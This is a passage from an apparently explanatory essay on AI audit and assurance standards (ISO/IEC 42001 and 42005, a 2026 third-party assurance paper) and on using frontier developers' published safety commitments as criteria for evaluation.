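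Together, the two standards supply much of what was missing in 2023 for one kind of audit, the outside review of a company's processes. A certifier can now check a hiring vendor's management system against one published standard, and the other covers the certifier's competence. It is now hard to argue that such reviews lack agreed criteria.

A vendor following ISO/IEC 42005 would consider whether its hiring tool might disadvantage older applicants and write down what it found. But neither that guidance nor an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate sets the largest acceptable gap between older and younger applicants, so that decision still falls to lawmakers.

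Methods for evaluating whole systems also remain immature. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) finds that few existing resources cover an evaluation from start to finish, are ready to use, or come with evidence that they work. It proposes a prototype and reports some early tests of it. The paper distinguishes assurance from audits, which it describes as more punitive and usually conducted after deployment, and it recommends third parties because they have fewer conflicts of interest.

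For frontier models, lawmakers could avoid some of the wait by using developers' own commitments as criteria. If a developer promises in a published safety framework to run certain tests before release, an evaluator can check whether it ran them and how it responded to the results. This is close to what Trail of Bits proposed to NTIA, and it has the same weakness if developers choose what to promise. The government-set standards that the coalition demanded in its letter to the Senate would avoid this weakness.
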